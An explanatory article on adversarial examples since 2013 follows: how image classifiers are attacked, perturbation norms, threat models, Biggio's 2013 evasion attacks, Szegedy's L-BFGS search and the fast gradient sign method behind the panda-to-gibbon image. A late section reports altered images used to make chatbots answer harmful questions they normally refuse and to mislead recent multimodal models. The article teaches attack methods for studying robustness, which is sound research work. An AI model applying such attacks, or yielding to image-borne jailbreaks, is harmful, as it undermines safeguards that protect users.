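# Adversarial examples since 2013: the panda image, the original attack methods and the growth of the literature

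## How an image classifier decides, and how a change to an image is measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often an image, that someone has slightly altered to make the model misclassify it. A person usually sees no relevant difference. In the best-known case, from 2014, a neural network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers changed its pixel values by amounts too small to see. The idea is older than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists 2004 attacks on spam filters among the early instances. Researchers began studying adversarial examples for deep neural networks in 2013.

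### Pixels in, probabilities out

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of 3hw values. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use this representation for their attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks that recognise photographs, the list has 150,528 entries.

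A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each label it has been built to recognise. A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds some constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per label, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

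pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

A network with three labels might give an image the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the classifier outputs "cat", the label with the highest probability.

Training sets the weights using the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.14 if the image above shows a cat and about 2.14 if it shows a dog. Training starts from random weights and lowers the average loss over many labelled images by gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds all these rates of change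 in one pass backwards through the layers, which makes the method practical for networks with millions of weights.

Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three public image collections, as Yuan, He and colleagues noted in an early survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017). MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has some 14 million photographs, but researchers normally use a subset with 1,000 classes.

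### Holding the weights still

Most attacks use the same methods as training, with one substitution. In their MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare the training and attack problems. Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes the attacker adds to the pixel values.

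Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The attacker therefore needs the rate of change of the loss with respect to each pixel value instead of each weight. These rates make up the input gradient. Backpropagation computes them too, by continuing the backward pass from the first layer to the image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes changing an image to raise the loss as in effect "undoing training", though the model doesn't change.

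Each entry of the input gradient shows whether raising one value in the image would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. If the entry is 0.001, raising that value by 0.03 raises the loss by roughly 0.00003, which is too small to matter on its own. If the entry is negative, the attacker lowers the value instead. An attacker can change all 150,528 values at once, and for small changes the effects roughly add up. This estimate holds only near the starting image, because the gradient changes as the pixels do. Attacks also keep every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image.

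### Three measures of size

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a truck. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a single number for the size of a list. Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for a perturbation with n entries:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a point in n-dimensional space. As p grows, the largest entry increasingly dominates the sum, and the limit, called the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value. The L0 norm is the number of values that differ. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of values in L0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts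 once.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, the L2 size of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. If instead a single black pixel in the original image turns white, three values go from 0 to 1, and the L2 size is the square root of 3, or about 1.7.

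| Change | L0 (values changed) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 150,528 | about 12.2 | about 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | about 1.7 | 1 |

Measured by L2, the faint change is seven times as large as the white dot, but measured by L-infinity, the dot is about 32 times as large as the faint change. The choice of norm therefore determines which attacks a test allows. The largest perturbation a test allows is called its budget, written ε (epsilon). An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the faint change but not the dot, while an L2 budget of 2 does the reverse.

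An L2 figure is also hard to interpret without the size of the image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 12.2 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.9 for an MNIST digit. The L-infinity size is 8/255 in all three cases.

### Why no norm matches what people see

"No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity," Carlini and Wagner wrote. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of a photograph is almost invisible to people but produces a large norm, because nearly every pixel gets a new value. A change with a small norm can also alter what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned an MNIST "3" into what people read as a "5"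 by changing 20 pixels. They also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and compared the result with the original photograph after adding random noise of the same L2 size. The two changes have the same norm because it adds up the changes to the pixels without regard to where they fall or what shape they make.

This matters for models designed to resist attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4 could alter its label. They redrew digits by hand within that budget, and human judges saw 88% of the redrawn digits as a different digit. The classifier's label matched the judges' on only 12% of the redrawn images, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, when the correct label had changed. A budget of 0.4 is very large, and the usual budgets for photographs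 are far too small to change the object itself.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures image changes with LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's activity at each layer. LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity well. But *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study that tested people on small image changes, cautioned against both pixel norms and measures based on network activity. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a perfect measure is out of reach for now, because building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If some distance always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image.

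Researchers use these norms partly out of habit. The 2019 study surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) report that researchers still default to p = 1, 2 or infinity and often choose the budget arbitrarily. In their tests, values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and making the changes vary smoothly.

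In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a better reason for using norm limits: they are exact, so anyone can check whether an attack kept to them. They accept that the limits are artificial and match real threats poorly, but add that a model which fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This is a judgement and has not been proved, though it is hard to see how a model that a faint change defeats would withstand an attacker with more freedom.

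### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of what security researchers call a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong label t that the attacker has picked in advance. Targeted attacks usually work by lowering the loss computed for t instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Yuan and colleagues explain that untargeted attacks are easier because many wrong labels count as success. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, for example, and an untargeted attack that swaps one for the other succeeds, although many people would make the same mistake. Making a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane is a much stronger demonstration.

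Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send in images and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the top label. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows how the network's layers are arranged but not its weights.

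Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial service. White-box tests are still the most common in the research literature, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and which assumes that the enemy knows how the system works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but the reverse does not hold.

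### The most damage, or the smallest change

Once a norm and a goal are chosen, the attack problem takes one of two general forms. In both, x + δ must remain a valid image.

Most damage within a budget: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Smallest change that succeeds: minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the classifier giving x + δ a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the label t)

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, calls the two families FixedBudget and MinNorm. FixedBudget attacks raise the loss as high as they can within a set limit on the change to the image. A higher loss does not always produce a wrong label, however. In the earlier example, an attack that cut the probability of "cat" from 87% to 45% would raise the loss from 0.14 to 0.80, but the classifier would still label the image "cat" if "dog" stood at 40%.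 MinNorm attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Because a label is either wrong or not, this condition has no slope for a gradient method to follow, so these attacks need a smooth substitute for it.

Researchers score the first family by its attack success rate, the share of test images for which the attack finds a misclassified version within the budget. Robust accuracy is the remaining share, which the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 makes it mislabel 700 of those. Under the definition in *AttackBench*, the 50 images that the model already got wrong count as successes needing no change, so the success rate is 75% and robust accuracy is 25%. A researcher who counts only the images that the model first got right would report a success rate of about 74%. Differences in the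 threat model matter far more, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against directly comparing success rates across different threat models or objectives.

Researchers usually score attacks in the second family by the mean or median size of the perturbations found. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Reporting the size for every image gives more information than a single success rate, because readers can then calculate robust accuracy at any budget. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and falls as the budget grows.

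Finding the true worst case for a deep network usually takes too much computation by either method, so attacks only approximate it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A better attack under the same budget can lower the measured figure, and a weak or badly configured attack can make a fragile model look safe.

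## The 2013 experiments that found the nearest misclassified image

### Spam filters and malicious PDFs

Spammers were rewriting messages to get past filters well before researchers altered photographs to fool image classifiers. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms treated the data as independent of the classifier. Spammers broke that assumption by learning what a filter caught and changing their messages, and engineers had to rebuild the filter by hand each time.

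These early studies examined linear filters, which give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total passes a threshold. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe the usual attack. The spammer starts with the words with the largest weights, misspells those typical of spam and adds others typical of ordinary mail. A few changes are enough to get the message past the filter, and it stays readable. The first formal analysis, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues in 2004, assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and proved that an attacker could efficiently reverse-engineer a linear filter well enough to find small changes that would evade it.

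Some researchers hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and theirs allowed a curved boundary. Their strongest attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the detector, which they attributed to the curved boundary. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a curved boundary.

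Later that year Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among them, presented an attack that could follow a curved boundary. Their classifiers compute a single score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

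Here d is a distance that suits the application and d_max is the budget. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step exceeds the budget, the attack moves the input back to distance d_max. It continues after the label changes and stops only when g no longer falls, because a defender could catch borderline inputs by shifting the threshold slightly.

They first tried the attack on a linear SVM they had trained on 100 MNIST digits to tell a "3" from a "7". The attack could change the grey levels by up to 5,000 in total, equivalent to turning about 20 black pixels white. The SVM labelled the altered "3" a "7", though it looked little like a "7".

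The main test used 500 malicious and 500 ordinary PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary files. The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. It took more additions to evade SVMs with curved boundaries.

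The attack initially worked much less well against a small neural network, because the network's score was almost flat in many places and gradient descent had no slope to follow. It worked much better once the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known ordinary ones. They also tested an attacker who couldn't inspect the classifier but trained a surrogate model on 100 files labelled by it. Attacks developed on the surrogate fooled the real classifier nearly as often. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this work was the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks.

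### Who came first

Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in Prague in September 2013, three months before *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), went online on 21 December. Biggio and Roli, who both worked on the earlier paper, object to histories that begin with deep networks. They point to the spam research and to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial settings, and argue that deep-learning researchers rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. They also credit their 2013 paper with the first experiment in which adversarial examples transferred from one model to another, and with the first adversarial digits against non-linear classifiers. The second claim is wrong, because the paper tested digits only on a linear SVM, and its non-linear classifiers were all PDF detectors.

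NIST credits both groups with independently discovering the gradient method, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli call it a "parallel discovery" from different premises. Their group wanted to evade detectors and had no need to make the changes invisible, while Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks learn. By date, Biggio and colleagues were first to use the gradient attack and a surrogate. But Szegedy and colleagues found that networks for recognising photographs fail under changes that people can hardly see, and most later research on images started from that finding.

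### Searching for the nearest image

Many methods in machine learning assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its class the same, as it does for people. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the nearest image to which a network gave a chosen wrong label t. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the object or its background to change visibly along the way. In the notation of the previous section, the problem is:

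minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the classifier giving x + δ the label t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

This is a targeted attack of the smallest-change kind, and solving it exactly is hard. As a smooth substitute for the condition on the label, the researchers used the loss for t:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. Suppose the best perturbation of each of four sizes gives the loss in the second column below, with the probability of t in brackets. The other columns show the total that the attack minimises for three values of c.

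| Size of δ | Loss for t | Total if c = 0.1 | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 (5%) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 (30%) | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 (61%) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 (90%) | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |

At c = 0.1 the penalty on size is small, so the lowest total is at size 2, which is more change than is needed to fool the network. At c = 3 the lowest total is at size 0.5, where t has a probability of only 30% and the attack fails if the original label has more. At c = 1 the lowest total is at size 1, and the attack succeeds. The right c differs from image to image, so the researchers ran a line search, solving the whole problem again for one value of c after another. They wrote that they wanted the smallest c that works, which would be correct if c multiplied the loss. In their formula c multiplies the size, so the smallest perturbation comes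 from the largest c that works.

For each c they used box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. A method that also uses the curvature, meaning how the slope changes from place to place, can take much better steps. But a full table of curvatures for an image with 150,528 values would have about 22.7 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over its last few steps, so it stores only a few lists of 150,528 numbers. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

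The method is slow, because every step needs at least one pass forwards and backwards through the network. With 50 steps for each of ten values of c, one adversarial example would take 500 such passes, about as many as training uses to go through 500 images once. The result is also only approximate, because a neural network's loss has many valleys and L-BFGS can end in one that is not the lowest, so a nearer misclassified image may exist. If the loss had a single valley, the penalty method would find the nearest misclassified image exactly.

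### Ostriches and unreadable digits

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small MNIST classifiers and two large networks. One was AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the leading method for recognising photographs. The other was trained on about ten million YouTube images, and the researchers had added a classifier on top to detect cars. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

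The researchers measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change to a pixel value, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They magnified the changes tenfold to make them visible in print. AlexNet labelled all the altered images in their figure "ostrich", regardless of what the originals showed. The researchers had picked the images at random and stressed that they had not selected the best results afterwards.

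The MNIST tests also covered simpler models. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. A linear classifier with no hidden layers needed a distortion of 0.062, so the weakness doesn't depend on depth. Training the linear classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights raised the required distortion to 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

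For comparison, the researchers added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

Much of this contrast arises because random noise is spread across many directions. An MNIST image has 784 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an L2 length of about 28, but it typically moves the image only about 1 unit along any one direction. An adversarial perturbation with a distortion of 0.06 has an L2 length of only about 1.7, all of it directed toward the decision boundary. A classifier with a flat boundary 1.7 units away would therefore classify most of the noisy images correctly and still misclassify the adversarial one. The experiment shows that a perturbation's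 direction matters far more than its size, but it doesn't show that misclassified regions are small or oddly shaped.

The researchers also trained an MNIST network on a mix of ordinary digits and a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing part of the pool as the network changed. Its test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, against about 1.6% with a penalty on large weights alone and 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Test error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These figures don't measure resistance to attack. Biggio and Roli note that Dalvi and colleagues had already retrained a spam filter repeatedly on simulated attacks in 2004.

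### Examples that fooled other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the examples depended on one model's weights by feeding those made for each MNIST model to the others. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest came from examples made for one linear classifier and tested on another, and examples with larger distortions generally transferred better. Some of the figures overstate the effect. The most heavily penalised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the network with 100-unit layers, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

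All these models had learned from the same digits, so shared training data might have explained the transfer. To check, the researchers split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained network A, with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units, and network B, with 123 and 456, on the first half, and network C, with the same layout as A, on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The researchers then made adversarial versions of the test digits for each network and tested all three networks on them, both with the original changes and with the changes enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

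| Altered test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Networks A and C had no training images in common, yet adversarial examples made for A with enlarged perturbations fooled C 43% of the time, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, they fooled C 5.9% of the time, only about four percentage points above its ordinary error. This is expected because a search for the nearest misclassified image stops just past one network's boundary, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Biggio and Roli therefore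 call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible, since an attacker who wants to fool an unseen model does better to go well past the boundary.

The evidence for transfer was still narrow. It came from small networks on one set of digits, and the researchers reported no transfer rates for AlexNet. Later studies measured transfer between large networks that classify photographs.

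### How much each layer can magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked whether a network's weights reveal the weakness without an attack. They used the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far a function can magnify a change to its input. Layer k has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r:

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

Here φₖ(x) is the output of the layer. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two outputs further apart, so only the weights can magnify the change. A table of weights can stretch a list of numbers by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value, which a computer can calculate. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, the researchers derived this value with a Fourier transform.

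The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers of weights were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, so even the first layer may nearly triple the size of a change. Because a change can grow at every layer, the bound for the whole network is the product of these bounds, about 790,000.

These are upper bounds. If the product were small enough, it would prove that the network has no adversarial examples within some distance, because no change that small could move the logits far enough to alter the label. A large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The change that one layer stretches most is rarely the change that the next layer stretches most, so the true magnification may be far below 790,000. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon University reading group, also objects that a Lipschitz constant describes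 the worst case over all possible inputs, while adversarial examples lie close to particular images. Szegedy and colleagues accepted that large bounds don't imply adversarial examples and that the bounds don't explain transfer. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, but didn't test the idea.

### The "pockets" hypothesis

The results were puzzling because a network that labels new images accurately has evidently learned something general, yet nearly every image has a misclassified neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this could be because adversarial images lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but occur almost everywhere. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are those that can be written as fractions. A number drawn at random from between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close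 to any point. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial image, although a directed search would find one near almost any test image.

They presented this as a guess and wrote that they did not deeply understand how often such images occur. The noise experiment fits the guess, but it also fits a much simpler explanation, as the flat boundary shows. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), the paper that introduced the panda image, attributed the weakness to the networks being nearly linear.

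### Reception and later recognition

In June 2014, KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* said the study had found the flaw in "almost every deep neural network" and suggested that the human brain might share it. The study had tested only a few kinds of network and no people. Goodfellow, a co-author of the study, later complained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that misconceptions had spread in the excitement.

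The Carnegie Mellon group discussed the paper that November. One member wondered whether the effect was a general feature of high-dimensional spaces, where most points in a region lie close to its edge. The slides also included a proposal to try the same experiment on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment 14 months earlier, which supports Biggio and Roli's complaint that researchers outside security had overlooked such work.

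ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave its 2022 Test of Time award to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for a 2012 paper on poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). The award did not cover the 2013 evasion paper. Another leading conference, ICLR (2024), made Szegedy and colleagues runners-up for its first Test of Time award, behind a paper on generating images. It credited them with having "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks" and the defences against them.

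## The panda image and the one-step gradient attack

The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed hundreds of passes through a network to alter one image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single gradient calculation, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and demonstrated with the panda image. They derived the method from their argument that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models. Most earlier guesses had instead blamed extreme irregularity in what deep networks compute.

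### What the figure shows

The figure shows two pictures and their sum. The left picture is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier from the same year, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The middle picture is coloured static, which is multiplied by 0.007 before it is added to the photograph. The sum, on the right, looks identical to the photograph, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the top label, so the probability of "panda" fell to at most 0.7%, and the loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.

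The static shows only the sign of each entry in the input gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that the classifier labels the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The pattern produces "gibbon" only in combination with this photograph and is not itself a faint picture of a gibbon.

According to the caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. This makes sense if the network's inputs ran from −1 to 1, because one of the 255 steps in an image file is then 0.0078, and 0.007 is about nine-tenths of a step. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step is 0.0039, so 0.007 would be nearly two steps. Neill Patterson interpreted the number the first way, as just under 1/128, in 2015 slides from the University of Toronto, though the slides misprint it as 0.07. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues,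 including Goodfellow, also put the change below 1/255 of the pixel range in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). On the 0-to-1 scale, the maximum change to each of the panda's pixels is thus about 0.0035, a ninth of the 8/255 in the earlier examples.

The change to each pixel was smaller than one step in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow explained that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers that went into the network, and that the 8-bit picture in the publication stayed the same. Anyone who copies the "gibbon" from the paper therefore gets the unaltered panda photograph. An attacker who had to send an ordinary image file would need to change pixel values by at least one full step.

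The figure shows one success on one network, by an attacker who had the network's weights and could feed input values directly into it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no success rate for ImageNet photographs. Elsayed and colleagues describe the altered panda as having only limited ability to fool other models, or even GoogLeNet after a geometric change such as a rotation. FGSM as published only pushes an image away from its correct label, so nobody needed to choose "gibbon" in advance, although an OpenAI explainer on adversarial examples describes the perturbation as calculated to make the network classify the image as a gibbon.

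### The panda since 2014

Nature's *AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?* (2024) suggested that the panda could be "artificial intelligence's most famous failure". A review of image recognition in radiology, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprinted the figure with the same confidence scores, 57.7% and 99.3%. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (2026) dates the panda to 2013 and credits it with opening the field, confusing it with the ostrich experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

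The picture has also encouraged the belief that adversarial examples are invisible by definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who claims to have coined the term, prefers to define them as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not a person can see the change. One of his examples is an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a commercial-quality model tagged only as "material".

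No one appears to have published a test of the 2014 panda on a recent model. Such a test would reveal little, since the perturbation was specific to GoogLeNet's weights and is missing from the printed picture. Researchers have instead made new attacks using panda images. Zhang Tong reported in *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard mistook a newly altered image of a giant panda for a woman. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2024 experiment on what it calls a classic panda image. The researchers adjusted the pixels until three chatbots that accept images answered harmful questions they would normally refuse, which is a different failure from misrecognition.

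Models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to make subtly altered images that misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They accept that critics of the panda-to-gibbon demonstration had reason to ask "so what?", but argue that such attacks matter now that people rely on these models to check facts and compare products.

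### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

FGSM is an approximate solution to the problem of doing the most damage within an L-infinity budget. Let g stand for the input gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n values in the image. Near the original image, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker wants the rest of the sum to be as large as possible. An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Together these choices give the FGSM perturbation:

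δ = ε × sign(g)

The straight-line estimate of the resulting rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). For an image with only three values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the values by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which should raise the loss by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. The third value moves as far as the first, although it contributes almost nothing, because this norm limits each value's change separately. An L2 limit applies to the total length of the perturbation, so the best perturbation is proportional to g.

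The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. To aim for a chosen label t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for t and subtracts ε times its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues found that other changes that needed little computation also worked, such as rotating the vector of pixel values by a small angle towards the gradient.

They chose the L-infinity norm because digital images have limited precision. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one step, so a sensible classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than a step everywhere. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture gives a second reason, which is that harmless noise can be a larger change in L2 distance than a change of digit. In MNIST, the closest pair of different digits by L2, a "4" and a "9", are 2.83 apart, but random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a "4" by 4.8 and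 leaves it looking like a "4". By L-infinity, the noise measures 0.3, while even the closest pair of different digits are 0.76 apart. A limit on L-infinity distance also stops an attacker from drawing or erasing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. Goodfellow nevertheless called the small-perturbation setting a toy game for basic research, with little relevance to most practical security problems.

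### Why many tiny changes add up

The argument that FGSM should work starts with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight wᵢ, all the terms are positive and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

For a photograph of 150,528 values, with weights of average size 0.01 and the panda's ε of 0.007, the weighted sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, when each change has the same sign as its weight. If the changes have random signs instead, about half the terms are negative and nearly cancel the rest. With n inputs and weights all of size m, the typical shift is then only εm√n, or about 0.03 here, which is smaller than the first by a factor of √n.

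| Image (values) | Shift with aligned signs | Typical shift with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | 0.05 | 0.002 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | 0.22 | 0.004 | 55 |
| 224 by 224 photograph (150,528) | 10.5 | 0.03 | 388 |

A shift of 10.5 is very large for a classifier. Raising one label's logit by 10.5 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 36,000, so a label that starts out 10,000 times less likely than the correct one ends up 3.6 times more likely. The weight of 0.01 is just an example. Weights a quarter as large would give shifts of 2.6 and 0.007, but the ratio between the two shifts would still be 388. Weights of unequal size make that ratio somewhat smaller.

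The perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.007 in every row, and the aligned shift grows because there are more inputs to change. A linear model with enough inputs can therefore have adversarial examples even though its boundary has no irregularities.

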